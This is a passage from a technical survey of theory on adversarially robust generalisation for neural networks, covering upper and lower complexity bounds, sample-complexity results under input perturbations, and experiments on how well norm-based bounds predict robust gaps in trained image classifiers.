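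Gridding also works for models whose weights have no useful finite cover, such as the kernel machines that Mustafa and colleagues mention. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel computes f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where φ maps the input to a feature vector of length 1 with infinitely many coordinates. If w can be any vector of length at most a, the volume bound for a cover of these weights is infinite, and no finite set of weight vectors covers all of them at any resolution finer than a. Maurey's lemma does not help either, because its list of signed coordinates would be infinite.

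The grid avoids this difficulty by fixing a finite set of T perturbed inputs. Their feature vectors span at most T dimensions, so we can apply Zhang's theorem, which does not depend on the dimension. The gridding lemma's Lipschitz condition also holds. If h is the width of the kernel, moving the input by a Euclidean distance r moves its feature vector by at most r/h, so the output changes by at most ar/h. For an ℓ2 attack of radius ε and a loss with slope at most 1, the complexity is then of order

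(a·ln(n)/√n) · √( ln n + d·ln(6εan/h) ),

apart from smaller logarithmic terms. With d = 1,024, ε = 0.5, a/h = 10 and n = 50,000, the last square root is about 120. This is a high price for the attack, but covering the weights would give no finite bound at all.

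## How much of the penalty is unavoidable

The weight-space bound has a factor of the width m, the perturbation-set bound has a factor of √d, and the uniform bound has norms that can implicitly contain either factor. Any of these factors could reflect a real difficulty or a loose proof, and only a lower bound can show which. A lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of a class shows that some network in the class has a large gap. A lower bound that holds for every learner is much stronger, since it means that no training method or choice of model can avoid the penalty.

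### A deep network that acts as a linear one

In their 2026 journal article, Xiao and colleagues prove that for some activation function and some data set, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least of order

B̃ · M₁⋯M_L / √n,

where M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j. Their activation function is the identity. The first weight matrix has a vector w as its top row and zeros elsewhere, and each later matrix has a single nonzero entry, M_j, in the top left corner. The network then computes M₂⋯M_L·⟨w, x⟩, which is a linear function whose weight vector can have any length up to M₁⋯M_L. A class is at least as complex as any part of it, so the lower bound for attacked linear classifiers applies.

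The result does not depend on the identity activation. Let all n training inputs be the same vector x of length B, labelled −1, and let the attacker move it by up to ε in Euclidean distance. With ReLU activations and w pointing along x, the attacker can raise the output to P = (B + ε)·M₁⋯M_L, so the worst-case margin is −P at every training point. The all-zero network has margin 0. If we pick the first network when the random signs add up to a negative number and the second otherwise, the complexity is at least

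P · E|Σᵢ σᵢ| / (2n) ≥ P / (2√(2n)) ≈ 0.35·P/√n.

This calculation uses one distinct data point and two networks, so it measures only the range of the outputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, the range is at most 1, and the same argument gives a lower bound of order 1/√n without norms. The calculation is therefore consistent with the refined weight-space bound, in which the product of norms appears only inside a logarithm.

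Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds depend differently on depth and width. For the earlier network with three layers of width 1,024, the upper bound is about 2,600 times the lower bound, ignoring constants. The 2018 layer-peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues, which assumes no attacker, has the same product of Frobenius norms and a factor of √L, but does not depend on width. It is therefore still open whether an attacker makes width matter. The lower bound does not resolve this, because setting ε = 0 only changes B + ε to B.

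Under spectral limits with many classes, some growth is unavoidable. Suppose that the input dimension, the width and the number of classes are all m, and every spectral limit is 1. The training set has n/m copies of each coordinate vector eⱼ, labelled as class j. Let the first matrix be diagonal with entries tⱼ equal to 0 or 1, and let the other matrices be the identity. With a required margin of 1, the ordinary loss on eⱼ is 1 − tⱼ, so the network can choose the loss of each group separately. An ℓ2 attack of radius ε changes a margin by at most √2·ε. Adding up the m groups gives a complexity of at least

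0.35 · (1 − √2·ε) · √(m/n).

The spectral weight-space bound has a factor of about m, while this construction gives √m. But the √m growth comes from the number of classes, and the construction gives no such factor for a network with one output.

### Covers that hold at every input

For every function f in the class, a uniform-norm cover at resolution τ contains a function within τ of f at every input. If the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the function's output, the adversarial losses of the functions in the cover form a cover of the adversarial loss class at the same resolution, because the maxima of two functions differ by at most the largest gap between the functions. This holds for any perturbation set inside the domain.

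*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) already contains a cover of this type. It treats each weight matrix as a point in a Frobenius ball and applies the volume bound, which limits the exponent for each layer to the squared width. The later weight-space covers are also uniform over all inputs of length up to B̃, so we can ask how small any uniform cover could be.

Deng, Shen and Xiong give a nearly complete answer for ReLU networks in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Their networks have S weights and biases, each limited to an interval [−b, b]. Different weights can define the same function. Multiplying all the weights and the bias entering a hidden neuron by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, changes nothing. Neither does renumbering the neurons in a layer. If a fully connected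 network has H hidden neurons in layers of widths m₁, m₂ and so on, the first symmetry removes H free directions and the second produces G = m₁!·m₂!⋯ copies of a typical network. The upper bound is

N(τ) ≤ (C/G) · (1/τ)^(S − H),

where C depends on the architecture, b and the size of the inputs but not on τ.

Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent when the hidden layers have at least two neurons. For networks with one hidden layer, the bound also includes the divisor G in the limit of small τ. For deeper networks, including the divisor requires that a network's function determine almost every set of weights up to the two symmetries, which is not known to hold in general.

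The exponent S − H is the number of independent weight changes that alter the function. In a convolutional network, rescaling reduces this number by one per channel.

For a wide network, the reduction is tiny. With 3,072 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output, S = 393,473. At τ = 0.01, rescaling divides the bound by 10^256 and renumbering divides it by about 4 × 10^215. Together they reduce the entropy by about 1,090, whereas S·ln(1/τ) is about 1.8 million. In a deep network of constant width m, H is only about 1/(m + 1) of S. So the weight-space cover is close to the best possible uniform cover at fine resolutions, and accounting for equivalent weights more carefully will not remove the factor m.

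The exponent probably carries over to norm-limited classes, since every norm limit allows all the matrices in some small cube. This is not immediate, because the networks in earlier sections have no biases. Maurey's lemma gives an entropy of order 1/τ², which is larger than the exponent implies at fine resolutions and smaller at coarse ones. The smaller value does not contradict the lower bound, which contains an unspecified constant and may require no more than one function at coarse resolutions.

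### Large covers and small complexity

A uniform cover of the networks gives a cover of their adversarial losses, but the converse fails, so these lower bounds do not transfer to the adversarial class. In the extreme case, suppose the attacker can replace any input with any other input in the domain. A network's adversarial loss then depends only on the label, so with ten classes it is described by ten numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class. At τ = 0.01, a grid of 50^10 points covers all the possibilities, so the entropy is at most about 39 for a network of any size.

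For linear classifiers, the attack hardly shrinks the cover. If all labels are +1, the attack lowers the margin by the same amount at every training point, so this amount cancels when we subtract one point's margin from another's. A cover that is accurate to τ at every training point therefore determines each difference ⟨w, xᵢ − x₁⟩ to within 2τ. If the sample has d + 1 points in general position, these differences determine w, and the cover needs at least (c/τ)^d members for some constant c, by a volume comparison.

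This is a lower bound on an adversarial covering number, and its exponent is d. Yet with Euclidean limits on the weights and the attack, the complexity of the same class has no factor of d. These results are compatible because Dudley's integral depends mostly on coarse resolutions, where much smaller covers exist. So even a proof that the adversarial class of a deep network has an exponent near S would not show that the bound on the gap needs its factor of √S. There seem to be no published lower bounds on the adversarial covering numbers of deep networks at these coarser resolutions.

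*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* gives an upper bound for linear functions that matches the known lower bound in its dependence on the norms and n but has an additional term of order d. For networks, the additional term is of order L·d·√(Σ(aᵢ/sᵢ)²). Bartlett and colleagues proved the lower bound in this comparison in 2017 for classes without an attacker, so it cannot be used to determine how much of the attack's penalty is unavoidable.

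### Fitting noise forces complexity

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from a robust gap and works back to the complexity of the class. It connects the gap to the law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke's result that a network needs many more weights to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all.

The labels lie between −1 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the attack has Euclidean radius ε. Let ν be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose that f has outputs between −1 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of at most Λ and an ordinary training loss of r₀. An attack changes the output by at most Λε, so the adversarial training loss is at most (√r₀ + Λε)². On new data, the adversarial loss is at least the ordinary loss, and no function can have an expected squared error below ν. Hence

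robust generalisation gap of f ≥ ν − (√r₀ + Λε)².

The standard theorem also bounds this gap from above by twice the complexity plus a sampling error. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected complexity of the adversarial loss class is at least

½ · [ ν − (√r₀ + Λε)² − 4·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ].

With ν = 0.25, r₀ = 0.04 and Λε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the complexity is then at least about 0.066.

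The bound requires noisy labels, a training loss below the noise level and a function f smooth enough that Λε < √ν − √r₀. More and colleagues state it for the class of all bounded Λ-Lipschitz functions, but the proof works for any class of bounded functions that contains f, including a class of networks. The lower bound is largest at ε = 0, where it is the ordinary gap from overfitting, and it shrinks as the attack gets stronger, so it does not show that the attack increases the gap. Width and input dimension do not appear in the bound.

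Combining this with an upper bound on the complexity of Lipschitz functions gives a lower bound on Λ of order n^(1/d), the same order Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. For CIFAR-10, this lower bound hardly grows with the sample size.

More and colleagues then restrict the class to functions with small adversarial loss and report that the order now depends on ε. For fixed ε and r₀, their new lower bound on Λ levels off at (√ν − √r₀)/ε as n grows. But the same functions also have small ordinary loss, so the result applies to them with ε = 0, where it again gives growth like n^(1/d). The levelling off is therefore a weakness of the bound at positive ε rather than a change in how smooth these functions can be.

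Another step in the same paper bears more directly on the penalty from an attack. For a Λ-Lipschitz function f, let f⁺(x) and f⁻(x) be the highest and lowest outputs the attacker can cause at x. Both are also Λ-Lipschitz in x, and the adversarial squared loss is the larger of (f⁺(x) − y)² and (f⁻(x) − y)². The complexity of a class of pointwise maxima of functions from two classes is at most the sum of the two classes' complexities. For the class of all bounded Λ-Lipschitz functions, an attack therefore at most doubles the complexity of the loss class, whatever the radius or dimension.

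The proof works because replacing a function by its worst case gives another function in the class. A class of networks with fixed width and norm limits generally lacks this property, since the worst-case output of a network need not be the output of another network within the same limits. The factor of 2 therefore does not apply to such networks, but it does show that taking a maximum over a high-dimensional set need not by itself cause a large penalty.

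### When every learner needs more data

If a bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√n, multiplying the bound by F means that F² times as many examples are needed to bring it back to the same value. A factor of √d therefore requires d times as many examples, and a factor of m requires m² times as many. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how many more examples robust learning actually needs in a simple model.

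Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ plus independent Gaussian noise in each of its d coordinates. The coordinates of θ have typical size 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, but there are so many coordinates that a linear classifier learned from one example, with weights w = yx, is 99% accurate.

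Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, one example is no longer enough unless ε is very small. For ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and ¼, averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples gives 99% robust accuracy once n is of order ε²√d. If θ is drawn at random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as high as random guessing would give.

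The lower bound depends on how well θ can be estimated from the sample. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √n/d^(1/4), and the largest is bigger by a factor of order √(log d). If ε exceeds the largest coordinate, the attacker can subtract y times the estimate from every input. Given the training data, the shifted inputs have the same distribution for both labels, so no classifier can tell the labels apart. The attacker needs the sample but not the classifier, and Schmidt and colleagues note that one perturbation per class is enough.

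In this model, the number of examples required grows like √d, up to a logarithm. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, learning to resist an attack with ε = ¼ requires about 6 examples when d = 10,000 and about 60 when d is a million. Some dependence on dimension is therefore unavoidable under ℓ∞ attacks, but this example accounts for only a factor of d^(1/4) in a bound on the gap, whereas a grid gives √d.

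In a second model, the penalty comes from the function class rather than from the learning problem itself. Each coordinate of x is now +1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden class pattern with a probability that exceeds ½ by an amount of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough without an attacker. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε of order d^(−1/4), learning a linear classifier with robust error clearly below ½ requires at least on the order of √d/log d examples. But since ε is below 1, replacing each attacked coordinate by its sign recovers the original input exactly, so a learner that does this first still needs only one example.

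Two ReLU neurons with biases can have nearly the same effect on each coordinate. With a = 1 − ε, the function φ(t + a) − φ(t − a) − a maps every attacked +1 to a and every attacked −1 to −a. The lower bound for linear classifiers is correct, but it does not apply to a network with such a first layer.

Other results concern worst-case distributions. Yin and colleagues cite work by Cullina and colleagues showing that an attack does not raise the VC dimension (a measure of how many points a class can label in every possible way) of linear classifiers. A sample proportional to the input dimension d is therefore enough with or without an attacker. But the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports a 2020 result that for some classes, every robust learner needs a sample that grows exponentially with d, even if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than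 d.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, define a dimension that is finite exactly when some method can robustly learn the class against the given perturbation set. The required sample size is at least of order the dimension divided by the permitted error, as the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also proves. The definition uses a graph that links possible labellings of samples, and converting it into a formula in widths and weight norms would be a separate problem.

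Error that grows with the number of parameters can also be unavoidable for every learner, if the sample is large enough. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance ν and no attacker, Deng and colleagues prove that no method can have a worst-case expected squared error below about ν(S − H)/n as n goes to infinity. The network's size stays fixed as n grows, so the result has little bearing on networks with more weights than training examples, which image classifiers usually have.

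Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, find a setting in which the attack does not raise the order of the sample size needed. They allow every classifier and assume that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. They study the adversarial error rate minus the lowest possible ordinary error rate. The best achievable worst-case value of this difference is of the order of a sum of two terms. The first depends on the sample size n and is the same as without an attacker, and the second depends on the attack radius ε but not on n. In two dimensions, with both their smoothness and margin parameters equal to 1, the sum is n^(−1/2) + ε. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, more than about 400 examples bring little further improvement.

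Knowing the distribution exactly would not remove the second term, because inputs near the boundary between classes can always be pushed across it. For a classifier fixed in advance, this term would raise the adversarial loss equally on training and test data, so it does not add to the expected generalisation gap. The rates hold for a fixed input dimension, with constants that may depend on it, so they do not contradict the √d that Schmidt and colleagues found by letting the dimension grow.

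## What trained networks show about the bounds

The upper bounds in the earlier sections limit the largest robust generalisation gap in a class of networks, but a trained network's gap may be much smaller. Experiments can show whether a bound is small enough to guarantee anything and, if it isn't, whether networks with larger bounds still tend to have larger gaps.

### Eighty-eight VGG networks

In their 2026 article, Xiao and colleagues tested their weight-space theorem on 88 trained networks. The networks were VGG convolutional image classifiers with 11 to 19 layers, each trained on 10,000 to 50,000 images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The ℓ∞ attacks had the usual radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, with 20 steps during training and 40 during testing.

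VGG-19 gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original images | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | Attacked images | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Original images | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked images | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The standard-trained network has no robust gap only because it fails on every attacked training image.

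For each network, Xiao and colleagues multiplied the Frobenius norms of the layers and divided the product by the margin γ. They set γ to the 5th percentile of the margins on the training images. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on attacked images.

Adversarial training gave a larger ratio of norms to margin for all four VGG architectures on both data sets. Most of the difference came from the norms, since the margins were only modestly smaller. The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret because, even with all 50,000 training images, the adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 classified only 19% and 21% of attacked test images correctly. Xiao and colleagues consider the training set too small for studying trends in the norms.

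### The size of the computed bounds

Xiao and colleagues report that the bounds for the CIFAR-10 networks exceed 10⁹. A bound on an error rate is useful only if it is below 1, so these bounds guarantee nothing about the networks. The figure of 10⁹ also understates the problem, because it refers to a plot of the norm products alone. The theorem multiplies this product by

48 · B̃ · √(D·ln(3L)) / (γ√n).

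The smallest product reported for an adversarially trained VGG-16 is 6.01 × 10¹². The usual CIFAR-10 version of this network has about 15 million weights. If we count each convolutional weight once and take B̃ = 30, γ = 5 and n = 50,000, the full bound is about 6 × 10¹⁶.

The refined weight-space bound, which has the norms inside a logarithm, is about 1,250 for the same values. This is an improvement of more than 13 orders of magnitude, but the bound is still uninformative because the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed ½. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, so bringing it down to ½ would take about 300 billion images.

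Bounds that use spectral norms are also too large. Xiao, Sun and Luo proved one in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) and trained VGG-19 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that adversarial training can make the norm-based factor in the bound significantly larger, and that this factor is larger for harder learning tasks.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) call both this bound and the 2022 perturbation-set bound vacuous for modern networks and data sets. Two of them also co-wrote the 2022 paper. For the uniform bound, the stylised three-layer example gave a complexity of about 390 even with very sparse weights.

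### Do the bounds explain the gap?

Xiao and colleagues also use the bounds to explain why the gaps in the table differ. They split each bound into a constant C, which depends on the sample size, the architecture and the attack, and a factor W, the product of norms divided by the margin. They treat each gap as roughly proportional to C·W. The adversarially trained network has a robust gap of 58.90% and a standard gap of 26.34%, and they attribute the difference to a larger C under attack. The standard-trained network has a standard gap of only 10.45%, which they attribute to its smaller W.

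The first comparison uses two different theorems. C under attack comes from their own bound and includes the width m, while C without an attacker comes from the layer-peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues, which has no explicit factor of width. The ratio of the two constants is

(1 + ε/B) · m · √(ln L).

Since m is at least the input dimension of 3,072, this ratio is more than 5,000 for VGG-19, whereas the measured gaps differ by a factor of 2.2. At ε = 0, the robust and standard gaps are the same, yet the ratio is still above 5,000. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the difference between two proof methods.

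A fairer comparison uses the weight-space theorem for both gaps. The attack then changes C only through input length, which increases by about 6% for a typical CIFAR-10 image. The margin also changes, because an adversarially trained network should have larger margins on original images than on attacked ones. Xiao and colleagues use the attacked margin in both cases, so their calculation leaves out this effect.

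Experiments with different attack radii raise the same difficulty. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the robust gap of ResNet-18 networks grew as the training radius rose from 0 to 8/255. The weight-space bound's explicit dependence on ε is too weak to explain much of this growth. Any larger increase in the bound would have to come from the norms and margins of the trained networks.

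The second comparison is between the standard gaps under the two training methods, and the same bound applies to both networks. The larger norms could explain the difference, but a bound this loose can increase while the gap stays the same or falls. For example, the plotted norm products are around 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ for VGG-11 and 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for VGG-19, but their robust gaps are in much the same range.

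How much the norms seem to matter also depends on which valid bound we use. Xiao and colleagues report a product of norms of 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training, about a third of the smallest value for adversarial training. Tripling the product triples the published bound but raises the refined bound by less than 2%. If we treated the refined bound as proportional to the generalisation gap, we would conclude that the norms hardly matter.

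The standard-trained network under attack does not fit the explanation either. Its C·W is larger under attack than on original images, but its gap falls from 10.45% to zero. Xiao and colleagues reasonably set this case aside as degenerate, but it also shows that any account of the gap has to include the training error.

### Weight decay

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, gives a more direct test of the role of norms. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 adversarially with and without it. Weight decay reduced both the norm product and the robust gap, as the theory would suggest, but its effect on the gap was small. All the plotted gaps are between about 58% and 70%, while the norm products vary by a factor of about 1,000 for VGG-16 and by more for VGG-19.

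They then raised the weight decay for VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009. Their other experiments mostly used 0.0005, which they had found best for robust accuracy. The robust gap was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error rose throughout. From 0.006 upwards, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images. This made the ratio of norms to margin negative, and it no longer measured complexity.

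At a weight decay of 0.009, the network learned nothing. (The article's main text puts the complete failure at 0.01.) Its training and test errors were both 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, so the gap was close to zero for much the same reason as in the standard-trained network under attack. Part of the narrowing at high weight decay therefore comes from worse performance on the training set, and the experiment cannot separate this from any direct benefit of smaller norms.

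Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit adversarially perturbed training images, which would force adversarial training towards large norms. They note that testing this would take larger experiments.

### Norms as predictors of the robust gap

A bound that is far too large could still help compare networks. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in architecture, training method, optimiser, batch size and several other settings. Their robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70%. The attack radius was again 8/255, and testing used a ten-step attack.

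They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the fraction of network pairs in which the network with the larger value of a measure also has the larger gap, minus the fraction in which it does not. A value of 0.18 means the measure orders about 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar attacked training loss |
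|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Attacked training loss | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.12 |

(The path norm is the network's output for an input of all ones after squaring every weight. The input gradient, measured on original images, describes how quickly the loss changes as the pixels change.)

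Within one architecture, the product of Frobenius norms ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. This supports the association that Xiao and colleagues found, but the product is a weak predictor. It did worse across architectures because the product has more factors in deeper networks. Its logarithm was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a deeper and wider residual network. The product of spectral norms, which gives the smaller weight-space bound, had almost no predictive value.

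Loss on the attacked training images predicted the robust generalisation gap much better than any norm did. Networks that fitted these images more closely had larger gaps, in part because a network that fails on the training set cannot have a large gap. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar loss on these images, the correlation between the Frobenius product and the gap fell to 0.11. Much of the norms' apparent effect may therefore reflect how well each network fits its training data, as in the weight-decay experiment.

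The results for margins depend on how the margin is defined. A smaller 10th-percentile margin on attacked training images went with a larger gap, as the bounds suggest (correlation 0.35). But when Kim and colleagues measured the margin in predicted probabilities and averaged it over all attacked training images, a larger margin went with a larger gap (correlation 0.79). This average is closely related to the training loss.

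Kim and colleagues then examined more than 100 published robust models. Within an architecture, the correlation for the Frobenius product averaged 0.12 (standard deviation 0.40) on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 (standard deviation 0.30) on CIFAR-100. They did not test the (2,1) or entrywise ℓ1 norms, so their study does not show how well the perturbation-set or uniform bound would rank networks.

Measures meant to predict generalisation can also be unreliable without an attacker. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on standard-trained networks and found none that worked in every setting. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile, in that modest changes to training can alter them greatly while barely affecting the network's performance on new data.

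### Robust bounds below 1

Useful numerical guarantees are possible for networks whose weights are random. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy found that the norm-based Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous for trained networks, but they obtained bounds below 1 for random-weight networks using a method called PAC-Bayes. PAC-Bayes bounds the average error of a network drawn from a probability distribution Q, rather than the error of every network in a class. The bound loosens as Q moves further from a reference distribution Q₀, which must not depend on the data used for the bound.

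Viallard and colleagues applied this approach to perturbed inputs in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and obtained bounds below 1. However, the main risk they bound is an average over perturbations. A network may have a low average error and still fail on the worst perturbation, so this guarantee is weaker than a bound on the adversarial loss.

In 2024, Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds for the worst perturbation by adding randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the network predicts this class with probability p > ½ under the noise, no perturbation with Euclidean length less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this length, called the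 certified radius, is about 1.16.

An example counts as an error unless the smoothed classifier labels it correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the attack radius. The resulting loss is never below the adversarial loss and contains no maximum over inputs. It is therefore an upper surrogate, like the tree transform and the semidefinite relaxation of 2018, and it bounds the error on new attacked data rather than the robust generalisation gap.

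Let r̂ be the average surrogate loss on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a slightly simplified form of their bound on the expected adversarial loss is

r̂ + √( (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from Q₀. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance σ_w² for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ_w². It contains no product of layer norms and no count of the weights. For example, with r̂ = 0.5, a divergence of 150, n = 15,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.57.

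The reference distribution has to be close to the final one, so Mustafa and colleagues trained its centre on part of the data. They used 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images to train the centre and the remaining 15,000 to compute the bound. The network had about 41 million weights, yet the bounds were below 1 and barely exceeded the certified error on test images. When they chose the reference distribution without data, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing.

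These guarantees cover Euclidean attacks on networks with random weights and smoothed inputs, so they do not apply to the VGG networks that Xiao and colleagues trained. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ∞ perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. With σ = 0.5 and the 10,000 noise samples per image that Mustafa and colleagues used, an exact confidence limit for p allows a certified radius of at most about 1.6, so the method could not certify any image against the full ℓ∞ attack.

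A separate test set usually gives a better estimate of one finished network's error than a generalisation bound does. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reports that even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary errors are much weaker than estimates from held-out data. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within about 1.6 percentage points of the expected error with 99% probability. The same calculation applies to the error under a fixed attack algorithm, but it does not explain why the error is high.

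### Robust accuracy with more data

Better training methods have reduced the robust gap on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which robust accuracy was about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. This 20-point gap is about a third of the VGG-19 gap, but training accuracy is also lower.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of strong attacks. Among its entries up to 2024, the best model for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on the original images. An adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same test. The best model is much larger than VGG-16, and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

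A larger sample also reduces the bounds, but not enough. If the 300 million synthetic images were independent draws from the true distribution, a 1/√n bound would be about 77 times smaller than with 50,000 images. For VGG-16 with the same norms and margin as before, the refined weight-space bound would fall from about 1,250 to about 16.
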